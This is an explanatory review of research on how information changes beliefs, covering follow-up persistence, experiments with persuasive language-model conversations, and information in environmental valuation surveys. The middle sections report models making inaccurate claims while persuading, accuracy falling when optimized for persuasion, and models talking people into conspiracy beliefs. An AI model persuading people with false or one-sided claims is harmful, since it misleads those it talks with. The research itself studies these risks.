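Beliefs about facts also tend to move partway back toward where they started. Haaland and colleagues collected experiments that measured learning rates twice, and the table shows how much of the original rate remained at the second measurement.

| What people learned about | Time until the follow-up | Share of the learning rate left |
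|---|---|---|
| Chance of a recession | 2 weeks | 41% |
| National debt | 4 weeks | 34% |
| Cost of living in a city | 5 weeks | 85% |
| Inflation in the United States, from official statistics | 2 months | 43% |
| Past growth in house prices | 2 months | 72% |
| Inflation expectations of other firms (asked of firms) | 3 months | 74% to 126% |
| House prices, from a source the respondent chose | 4 months | 45% |
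| Inflation, unemployment and growth (asked of firms) | 6 months | 0% |

Most of these rates lie between a third and three quarters, but they don't fall steadily with time. Five weeks after learning about the cost of living, people had retained much more of the information than they had four weeks after learning about the national debt. The rate of 126 percent means that either firms relied on the information more after three months than at first, or one of the two estimates was wrong.

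The learning rate can fall for reasons other than forgetting. An inflation figure that is six months old is less useful for predicting prices, so a sensible manager would give it less weight even if she remembered it perfectly. The national debt hardly changes in four weeks, so forgetting is a better explanation for a fall in the learning rate about debt over that period.

Much of an effect can fade within days. Blesse and colleagues questioned 80 percent of their respondents again after a median of three days. By then, the effect on beliefs about whether information changes support for redistribution had fallen from 16.6 percentage points to 7.9. About 48 percent of the effect remained, similar to the share that remained a month after people read the newspaper articles.

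### Why effects shrink

Opinions may revert because people forget the fact, hear something that contradicts it, or stop giving the subject the extra attention the survey drew to it. These explanations imply different patterns in who returns to their earlier view and when.

If the effect fades because people forget the fact, it should last among those who still remember it and disappear among those who don't, and a reminder should restore it. People can forget very quickly when they have several similar things to remember. In the experiments with invented products, most had forgotten the statistic within a day.

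Contrary information should weaken the effect of the supplied information most on subjects that are often in the news. People might remember that aid takes 1 percent of the budget but go back to wanting it cut after hearing that officials stole some of it. A researcher can test this directly by giving a random part of the sample an opposing message between the two surveys.

If attention is responsible, people should still know the fact at the follow-up but give it less weight. In Coppock's example of a weighted sum, new information and an emphasis frame each add a weight of 0.3 at first. The information's weight later settles at 0.2, leaving two-thirds of its effect, while the weight added by the frame shrinks to 0.1, leaving a third.

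Coppock and colleagues think attention best explains their newspaper results. They suggest that the articles informed people and drew attention to their subjects, and that the extra attention wore off within ten days, leaving the effect of the information. The results barely changed between days 10 and 30, which also counts against the idea that a steady stream of contrary information weakened the effect, although rail funding may not have been in the news much. But forgetting is often fast at first and slow afterwards, so it could produce the same pattern. A follow-up survey that asked about the facts in each article as well as the policy would help to separate these explanations.

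Demand effects should also fade if people forget what the researcher wanted or stop caring. An obfuscated follow-up should eliminate them even the next day, whereas the effects of real learning should mostly remain.

Some psychologists have proposed that a message's effect can grow with time. In this "sleeper effect", people first discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the source but remember the message. Attempts to demonstrate it have usually failed, and none of Coppock's 18 experiments had an effect that was absent at first and clear later. He concedes that his experiments probably didn't create the conditions the theory requires.

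### The people who come back

All these estimates depend on people who answered the later survey. In the online newspaper experiment, 84 percent returned after 10 days and 69 percent after 30. The return rates didn't differ clearly between those who had read an article and those who hadn't. Coppock assumes that what each person read didn't affect whether they returned, and he calculates both the immediate and the later effect only for those who returned.

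That makes the comparison fair for the people who came back, but it doesn't measure persistence among the rest, who may have been less interested in the subject and quicker to forget. If the effect was the same size for everyone at first, and had disappeared completely among the missing 31 percent, persistence in the whole sample would be 0.69 × 50 = 34.5 percent instead of 50.

Small follow-up samples can also make a lasting effect look as if it has disappeared. In an experiment that Coppock describes, a message about special interests raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later, the effect was 0.41 points, but only about half the participants had returned. The later effect wasn't significantly different from either zero or 0.71. Reporting that it "did not persist" would be misleading, because the data were also consistent with it persisting in full.

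Haaland and colleagues recommend starting with 1,000 people per group if the researcher expects to lose 30 percent of them before the follow-up, which leaves the 700 needed to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. If the effect has halved by then, detecting it would require four times as many people, or 2,800 per group. With the same dropout rate, the researcher would have to start with 4,000 per group.

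Most follow-ups take place within eight weeks, because more participants usually drop out over longer periods. A rare exception is *Mind the Income Gaps?* (Becker, 2019), which gave Americans accurate information about income gaps between people of different sex, race and family background. The effects on support for redistribution lasted more than a year, but the follow-up could reach only people who had left an email address in the first survey.

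## Conversations with language models that argue from facts

A survey experiment usually gives everyone the same few facts, whatever their reasons for holding an opinion. A conversation with a language model can draw out those reasons and address them, and can supply dozens of facts in a few minutes. Since 2024, researchers have had people talk with models instructed to persuade them. These conversations have usually changed participants' answers more than a single policy fact does.

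*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and the written instructions it received. Across these conditions, a conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points on average.

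Other participants only read a 200-word message written by a model. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more than reading its message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply that each model's message moved opinion by about 7 points, so reading alone had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third may come from the model making more claims rather than from the back-and-forth. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for many more claims than fit into 200 words.

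The researchers tested eight prompts. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best prompt beat the plain one by only 1.4 points. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain prompt: deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties the position to the listener's values.

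Personalization added 0.4 points on average, and less than one point in every version tested. In one version, the model received the person's initial rating and written reasons in advance. In others, the researchers used traits such as age and party to train the model or choose its replies. A model without advance information could still learn a person's reasons during the conversation, so these results don't show that answering those reasons is useless.

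### How much each claim adds

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information prompt worked because it made the models state more facts. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims also changed opinions more. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

That estimate rests on very few data points. The researchers averaged the claims and opinions for each of the eight prompts in each set of conversations, then compared those averages. The correlation was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so the number of claims could explain anywhere from 0.25 to 98 percent of the variation between prompts. The interval for the 0.30 is much narrower (0.23 to 0.38), but it doesn't account for anything else the prompts may have changed besides the number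 of claims.

The prompts almost certainly changed more than the number of claims. A model told to tell stories makes fewer claims than one told to supply evidence, but its conversations also differ in other ways. Suppose the information prompt adds ten claims and 3 points of persuasion. If 2 of those points come from staying on the subject, each claim adds 0.10 points instead of 0.30. The instrumental-variable estimates described earlier have the same weakness.

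Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that information density explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions. The same objection applies, since a model that makes more claims may also choose more relevant ones or write better.

Randomly varying the number of claims would solve much of this problem. A researcher could prepare 20 checked facts on each issue and have the model use 5, 10 or 20 of them, picked at random, in messages of equal length. Picking the facts at random matters because a model that chose its own five would probably choose the best ones. The experiment would also show whether the twentieth fact adds as much as the fifth.

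*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a larger number might make it likelier that one of them matters to the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The second explanation implies diminishing returns. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of addressing what a person cares about, 12 claims give a 46 percent chance that at least one does, and 37 claims give an 85 percent chance. A model that already knew the person's concern might need only one claim.

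### Slowing the model down

The 2026 experiments came closer to directly varying the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations, without telling participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included the top tenth of entrants in an online persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best persuaders in most of the human groups could win up to £1,000. In one condition, the researchers limited the model to messages about as long as the debaters' and sent about as slowly.

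| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results, but limiting the AI eliminated its lead over them.

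The limits reduced the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and the effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim removed. But they also cut the average message from 294 words to 55 and made people wait about a minute and a half for each reply. Participants' ratings are some evidence of which change mattered. The limits lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants had learned by about 12 points each, but ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7.

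The coached debaters' results suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies that the debaters made about 4.6 afterwards. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. If each claim added 0.30 points, the AI should have led by about 2.2 points, but the confidence interval rules out a lead of more than 1.6. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive individually, or the debaters must have persuaded people partly by other means.

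### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim in the 2025 experiments on a scale from 0 to 100. It rated 19 percent of the claims at 50 or below, which the researchers counted as inaccurate. In a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that prompt, 62 percent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Perhaps a model told to give more facts soon runs out of true ones that support its argument.

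Training could affect accuracy as well. The table shows four comparisons, with changes in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
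| Telling one Llama model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But optimizing only for persuasion may well produce more falsehoods. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' method picked as likely to be most persuasive, opinion moved 15.9 points. The models made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent. People therefore heard roughly three times as many true claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many false ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

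The false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive. The Llama model told to make things up wasn't more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction barely changed its accuracy.

False claims may persuade as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. True and false claims were also equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The researchers didn't randomly assign claims to be true or false, so these associations don't prove that accuracy makes no difference.

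*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether models can persuade in both directions. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The models could also persuade people to believe the theory. If the model had deceived a participant, the researchers told them afterwards and had the model correct its false claims in a second conversation.

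### Conspiracy beliefs

Research on conspiracy theories had already drawn wide attention to AI persuasion before the large political experiments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 conspiracy believers each discussed their own theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised researchers who thought such beliefs resist evidence because they satisfy psychological needs.

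A 20 percent reduction would lower a belief rating of 80 out of 100 to 64, which still leans towards belief. Most participants still believed their theory after talking to the chatbot, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. In the same article, the psychologist Robbie Sutton objects that the needs behind the beliefs remain.

The reduction was nevertheless large for this field. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz in which interventions against conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. The AI conversations had effects of 0.79 and 1.15. Part of this gap may come from measuring effects in standard deviations, because believers' answers probably vary less than the general public's.

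In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, removing one feature of the conversations at a time to identify what made them work. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, called the conversation a debate, told the model to inform instead of persuade, or halved the length of its replies. It also persisted when the model sent a single message tailored to the person's reasons.

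Only telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning substantially reduced the effect. An earlier version of *Just the facts* reported no effect in that condition. Because the instruction ruled out both facts and arguments, the result can't show which mattered more. The researchers planned their groups to be large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so the test of shorter replies could easily have missed a reduction of one fifth.

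The experiments also tested two other explanations for the lower ratings. People chosen because they gave a high rating tend to give a lower one the next time, even if nothing has changed their minds, so a control group talked with an AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Participants might also have rejected only the specific evidence cited in the statement they rated, but the effect persisted when the researchers left that evidence out.

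*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 participants. Fact-based conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human.

### Candidates and donations

Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that talking for about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada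 and Poland, and they reached double digits in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure.

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this research, says such differences are to be expected. People have usually heard a lot about a presidential candidate and know where their party stands, but they may have given little thought to a minor policy.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success out of the 27 strategies the models used. Arguments about policy persuaded more than arguments about character, according to Nature Asia (2025). The models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

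Facts that change people's opinions may have little effect on their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and conversation types and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. In a second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour, such as signing a petition.

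Facts about what a donation would achieve may work better. In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model gave people such facts about Save the Children before they decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The conversation raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The researchers didn't test the model without those facts, so they can't tell how much of the 21 pence was due to the facts.

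### Why a fact sheet does less

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, compared talking to a language model with reading a fact sheet. They surveyed people within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, each time choosing people with conspiratorial views about the event. Some discussed their theory with a model, some read a list of the known facts, and some discussed an unrelated subject with a model.

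The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points for the Trump shooting and 7.5 points for the Kirk shooting, compared with the unrelated conversation. These reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points larger than those from the fact list, so the list lowered belief by only about 1 point. The debunking conversation and the list differed in at least four ways.

The first possible explanation is that the model responded to the person's own reasons. A list of facts about the gunman may not cover the detail that made someone suspicious. This would also explain why a single message was enough in *Just the Facts*, where the model had read the person's reasons before writing it.

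The conversation could also include more facts, though this can't be the full explanation. In the first days after the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the attacker, the model relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more on warning against hasty conclusions, asking questions and recommending credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, yet the effect was about the same size.

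Time and attention probably matter as well. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* tested the effect of supplying many facts without an AI persuader. Just before the 2024 election, 871 conservative Republicans studied either about 24 short lessons on election security or similar lessons on the branches of government. An AI tutor answered questions about the lessons, and participants earned bonuses for learning the facts, whatever they believed afterwards. The election lessons raised confidence in American elections by 9.6 points out of 100, and by 14.7 points among those who started below the midpoint. In earlier studies, brief corrections had mostly failed to change these beliefs.

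Finally, a persuader leaves out facts that favour the other side, while a neutral fact sheet includes whatever is true and important, so its items can push a reader in opposite directions. This one-sidedness may explain much of the apparent advantage of AI in politics. Coppock and colleagues found that newspaper opinion articles shifted views by half a point on a seven-point scale. That is one-twelfth of the scale's range, or about 8 points out of 100, close to the 9.4 points for an average AI conversation. The comparison is rough because the studies used different issues, countries and questions, but the effect of AI conversations looks much less remarkable when compared with that of a newspaper column instead of a single budget figure.

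### After the conversation

Several teams questioned participants again later. The table shows how much of the immediate effect remained.

| Experiment | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on election security (*Accurate Information*) | 2 weeks | 32% to 38% |
| Policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Candidate preference (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | about a third |
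| Policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The first row is a cautious estimate, because the researchers assumed that the lessons had no lasting effect on anyone who didn't return. Trump's victory between the two surveys may also have raised the control group's confidence. The one-month figures are a little lower than for the newspaper articles, where half of the effect remained a month after people read them.

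The last row shows the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far. The effect of the AI conversations fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Politeness to the researcher can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. But if a campaign held its conversations in January, little of the effect would remain by an autumn election. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

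Costello, Rabb and colleagues also tested whether debunking one conspiracy theory made people less receptive to the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a second gunman. People who had been through the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth about him would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The debunking had no significant effect on beliefs about that attack, though it slightly reduced belief in conspiracies in general.

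### Paid to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas most people can ignore a chatbot that brings up tax policy. Science Media Centre Spain raises this problem of self-selection, and Nature Asia adds that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them.

In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fixed fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so payment doesn't fully explain why they kept listening. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the conversations engaging. It is good evidence that people who have started such a conversation will often continue, but we can infer little from it about how many would start one unpaid. Someone who has set aside time for a survey may also be more patient than someone interrupted while shopping.

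For a campaign, the number of people who talk to a chatbot can matter more than how much it changes their opinions. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 1 percent of voters talk to it, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. An advertisement that reaches half of voters and moves them by 1 point shifts average opinion five times as much. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Those people don't need to be paid to start a conversation, but they usually choose the subject themselves, and the chatbot usually has no instructions to change their minds.

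A field experiment could measure both how many voters accept a conversation and how far it moves them. Researchers would offer the conversation to a random half of a list of voters, without paying them to take part, then survey both halves some weeks later in a study that seemed unrelated. They would compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. If 5 percent accepted and moved by 10 points, the difference between the halves would be half a point, which would take a very large sample to detect.

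## Information and willingness to pay in valuation surveys

In the chatbot experiments, researchers could compare people who had discussed a policy with people who hadn't. Environmental valuation surveys can't leave one group uninformed, because people can't say what saving a wetland is worth to them until they know which wetland it is, what would happen to it and how they would pay.

The usual method is contingent valuation. Researchers describe something that has no market price, such as clean water in a bay, and a programme that would protect or improve it. They name a way of paying, such as a rise in local tax, and ask whether the household would pay a stated amount, which they vary at random. Suppose 80 percent would pay £10 a year, 60 percent £30, 30 percent £60 and 10 percent £100. Then 20 percent would pay £10 but not £30, and a cautious researcher records their willingness to pay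 as £10. Treating everyone this way gives an average of

(0.2 × 10) + (0.3 × 30) + (0.2 × 60) + (0.1 × 100) = £33

In a region with two million households, the programme would be worth at least £66 million a year.

Valuation surveys matter most for places that people value but will never visit, because their spending does not reveal that value. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) estimated the loss of this kind of value at about $2.8 billion in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, prepared for the state government.

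Everyone in a valuation survey reads a description before answering, so the description is an information treatment with no untreated group. Researchers can only vary what it includes.

### What new facts should do

Economists define willingness to pay as the payment that would leave a person exactly as well off with the programme as without it:

U(q₁, y − WTP) = U(q₀, y)

U is the person's wellbeing, q₀ and q₁ are the condition of the good without and with the programme, and y is income. A fact can change the person's answer by changing their beliefs about any of these.

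Suppose a woman would pay £1 a year for every home that a new wetland protects from flooding. She thinks it will protect either 20 homes or 100, with equal probability, so she offers £60. Learning the true number should change her offer to £20 or £100. If she then learns that flood walls already protect most of those homes, she should offer less, because the walls are a substitute. She should also offer less if she learns that her tax bill is about to rise to pay for a new school, since she will have less to spend. News about other goods can also raise the value. For example, a footpath is worth more to someone who learns that it leads to a nature reserve.

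Bergstrom, Stoll and Randall (1990), in *The Impact of Information on Environmental Commodity Valuation Decisions*, used theory to predict how information would affect willingness to pay and tested the prediction in a survey about wetlands. Information changed willingness to pay in a way that fitted the theory, and they concluded that accurate valuation depends on information. On this view, a change in a person's answer isn't a bias if they have learned something relevant.

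*Information, consequentiality and credibility in stated preferences* (Welling, Zawojska and Sagebiel, 2020) reports that additional information often raises willingness to pay, although some studies have mixed findings. This pattern is a little suspicious, because good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out if people's guesses were right on average and researchers chose facts without regard to whether they were favorable. Perhaps people underrate environmental goods, or will pay more once they are surer what they are buying. The survey descriptions may also list mainly benefits.

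A description can also tell people why they should care. "The marsh shelters young fish" is a fact about the marsh, "we owe it to our grandchildren" is an argument for paying, and "the marsh is a vital nursery for fish" combines the two. *The Effects of Information in Contingent Markets for Environmental Goods* distinguishes between forming a value and stating it. A respondent who reads that the government will act on the survey has learned nothing about the marsh, but she may answer more carefully, or exaggerate in the hope of getting it protected. In *Information, consequentiality and credibility in stated preference surveys*, Welling, Zawojska and Sagebiel found that information about the policy context can affect answers about urban greenery and climate adaptation.

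### A cinema described in two ways

In *Information Bias in Contingent Valuation*, Ajzen, Brown and Rosenthal (1996) tested how much the arguments in a description affect what people say they would pay. They told 192 students at the University of Massachusetts that the university was planning a campus cinema, and asked what extra fee they would pay each semester. Some students read an article with strong arguments, which said that existing facilities were inadequate and that the new cinema would show art films and students' own work that commercial cinemas didn't. Others read that the area already had plenty of cinemas, but that it would be nice to have one on campus with comfortable seats.

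Students would pay $18.79 on average after the strong article and $7.78 after the weak one. The difference depended on whether they expected to use the cinema. It was $16.00 when the cinema was due to open in 18 months and $6.02 when it was due to open in four and a half years, after they had left.

Ajzen and colleagues call this information bias, but the two articles described different cinemas. A student who wants to see art films has good reason to pay more for a cinema that will show them. The same problem affects their other product, a device to help people concentrate in noisy places. The strong version described a device that cancelled the noise, and the weak version described one that drowned it out with another loud sound. Students the device was intended for would pay about twice as much for the noise-cancelling one, which seems sensible.

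Another part of the experiment is better evidence of bias. Before reading about the cinema, students unscrambled sentences in what they thought was an unrelated study. For half of them, most of the sentences were about generosity, such as "Sara likes to help others", and for the other half, most were about self-reliance. This made almost no difference when the cinema would open soon ($14.50 and $14.08). When it would open after the students had left, the generosity group was willing to pay $15.62 and the self-reliance group $8.94. None of the sentences mentioned a cinema, so the students hadn't learned anything about its value. The result may not be reliable, because later researchers have failed to replicate many experiments that used hidden prompts like these.

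### Whether learning changes the value

The students were not tested on what they had learned from either article. *Effects of Experience, Knowledge and Signals on Willingness to Pay* (LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey that did measure knowledge, in which 397 Norwegians were asked about protecting cold-water corals. Hardly anyone has seen these corals, which mostly live more than 100 metres down. Respondents heard a presentation, took an eight-question quiz, then made 12 choices between protection plans that differed in size, cost, importance to fish and value to industry.

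A choice experiment is a variant of contingent valuation. A regression estimates how much each feature adds to a plan's appeal, and dividing that by the effect of cost gives the amount people would pay for the feature. In one version of the model, being important to fish added 0.7123 to a plan's appeal, while each extra 1,000 kroner a year subtracted 0.4533. People would therefore pay about 1,571 kroner a year for that feature (0.7123/0.4533 = 1.571 thousand).

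People who got seven or eight questions right would pay 3,121 kroner ($530) a year for the best plan, compared with 1,109 kroner ($188) for everyone else. People who care about the sea may also have listened more closely to the presentation, so the difference doesn't show that knowledge made people willing to pay more.

Half the respondents, chosen at random, learned their quiz score before making their choices. The score told them nothing new about corals, but learning it raised willingness to pay among high scorers and not among low scorers. LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues put the increase at $150 to $200 in the working paper and at $85 to $129 in the published version, *The value of familiarity*.

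The size of the increase is very uncertain. In the working paper, high scorers who didn't know their score valued the smaller of two expansions of the protected area at minus $142, as though they would want compensation for it, with a standard error of about $75. Learning that they had scored well may have made people more willing to pay by giving them confidence in their knowledge, or by flattering them into acting like someone who cares about corals. In either case, respondents' answers can depend on their beliefs about how much they know, as well as on their actual knowledge.

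Needham, Czajkowski and colleagues (2018), in *What is the causal impact of information and knowledge*, invited 4,000 households near the Tay Estuary in Scotland to take a survey about turning land into wetland to reduce flooding. Respondents took a nine-question quiz and then received three, six or nine facts, each answering one of the questions. The facts included ones they already knew, so that a longer list would contain more new information. Respondents then ticked the amounts they would pay in extra council tax, up to £150 a year, and took the quiz again.

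| Correct answers at first | Facts supplied | Correct answers afterwards | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 3 | 3.5 | £45.17 |
| Up to 3 | 6 | 4.5 | £51.47 |
| Up to 3 | 9 | 4.9 | £42.01 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 | 5.4 | £37.99 |
| 4 to 6 | 9 | 6.3 | £47.66 |
| 7 to 9 (only 12 people) | 9 | 8.2 | £45.00 |

Needham and colleagues found that people learned less than half of the information that was new to them. On average, participants saw 3.11 new facts and answered 1.38 of the matching questions correctly afterwards. Among those who started with little knowledge, going from three facts to six added about one correct answer. Going from six to nine added about half a correct answer, an increase that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

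Willingness to pay did not clearly rise or fall with knowledge. Among people who started with little knowledge, one more correct answer lowered willingness to pay by an estimated 13 pence, using instrumental variables. But the 95 percent interval runs from about −£9 to +£9, or a fifth of the average value in either direction. The study therefore rules out very large effects of learning these facts, but not moderate ones.

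Chance could easily explain the fall from £51.47 to £42.01, since a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a margin of error of about £15. In the 2018 paper, the fall is statistically significant in the simplest regressions but not among people who thought the survey might influence policy. The fall could also mean that nine facts were too many, and *What is the Causal Effect of Information and Learning* (Czajkowski, Hanley and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft from the same team, reported signs of overload.

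The choice of facts may explain why learning had so little effect. Everyone had already read where the wetland would be and how many homes it would protect. Someone worried about her own house had little reason to change her offer when she learned how wetlands help birds, just as people worried about wages had little reason to respond to learning how many immigrants there were.

Some earlier experiments suggest that information matters more to people who start with less of it. Needham and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Linus Hasselström and Cecilia Håkansson in which people who knew little about the good valued it differently depending on whether its description was detailed or vague, while people familiar with it did not. In a 2002 study by John Hoehn and Alan Randall, the same new information raised the amount some people would pay and lowered it for others, and an average can hide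 these opposing changes.

### The NOAA panel and the scope test

Exxon and the economists it hired attacked the use of surveys to set damages. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency that had to write the rules for assessing oil spill damage, asked a panel of five economists and a survey researcher for advice. In their *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), Arrow, Solow and colleagues accepted that surveys could give courts a starting point, but only under strict conditions.

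Several of these conditions concerned information. Researchers had to describe the damage and the programme accurately, and check that respondents understood and believed the description. Just before asking about the price, they had to remind people that substitutes existed, such as similar places the spill hadn't reached, and that paying would leave less money for other things. The panel worried that people who had spent half an hour hearing about one oil spill would forget other things they might want to pay for. Both reminders should normally lower the amount people say they would pay, so a survey that omits them is likely to produce an estimate that is too high.

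The panel also wanted evidence that people would pay more to prevent more damage, a requirement now called the scope test. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics concluded that people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, not for birds. Defenders pointed out that the survey had also described these numbers as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the bird population, so respondents might reasonably have thought none of the three numbers mattered much. Later surveys have often passed the test, including the first one based on the panel's guidelines.

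The test is much easier to pass if each person sees several sizes. The Norwegians, for example, could compare a protected area of 5,000 square kilometres with one of 10,000, and many people would feel silly offering the same amount for both. In a stricter test, each group sees only one size.

A survey can pass a scope test even if the difference in willingness to pay is smaller than it should be. People who would pay £40 to clean one lake and £44 to clean ten have responded to scope, but only slightly. They may have barely noticed the number of lakes, or they may only ever swim in one. Under economic theory, more of a good thing shouldn't be worth less, but the theory doesn't determine how much more it should be worth.

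### Values held or built on the spot

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that people construct a value for a good while answering a valuation survey, whereas economists who use these surveys have usually assumed that people already have a value and that a careful question can retrieve it. They list earlier criticisms of contingent valuation, including that questionnaires leave out important information and that context affects the results. They compared the researcher to an architect rather than an archaeologist, and proposed helping people construct the value well by breaking the decision into parts and weighing each one.

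The experiments don't settle whether people already hold these values or construct them when asked. Unscrambling sentences or learning a quiz score shouldn't change a value that people already held, so those results favour construction. In the Tay survey, people learned new facts but their offers barely changed, which fits better with values they already held. It could also fit with construction if people based their offers on something the facts didn't address, such as how much money they could spare.

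A person can also hold a firm preference without having a price for it. Someone who has loved seabirds all her life has probably never worked out what a colony is worth to her in council tax. She has to construct the figure, but she bases it on a stable preference. Facts about the birds should therefore change her answer in a sensible direction, although it will still depend on the survey's wording and the amounts offered.

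### How much to tell respondents

Even a perfectly fair description makes it harder to estimate what the public would pay. A sample may match the population in age, income and region, but after a twenty-minute briefing on wetlands, the respondents know more about the subject than the public does.

One position is that the survey should measure the values people already hold. Economists who estimate demand from market data take buyers' knowledge as given. LaRiviere and colleagues liken informing respondents about a public good to giving shoppers a free sample before measuring their demand. The resulting estimate may be accurate for people who have received the information, but most of the public never will. A government that relies on it may spend taxpayers' money on something few of them would have chosen to buy.

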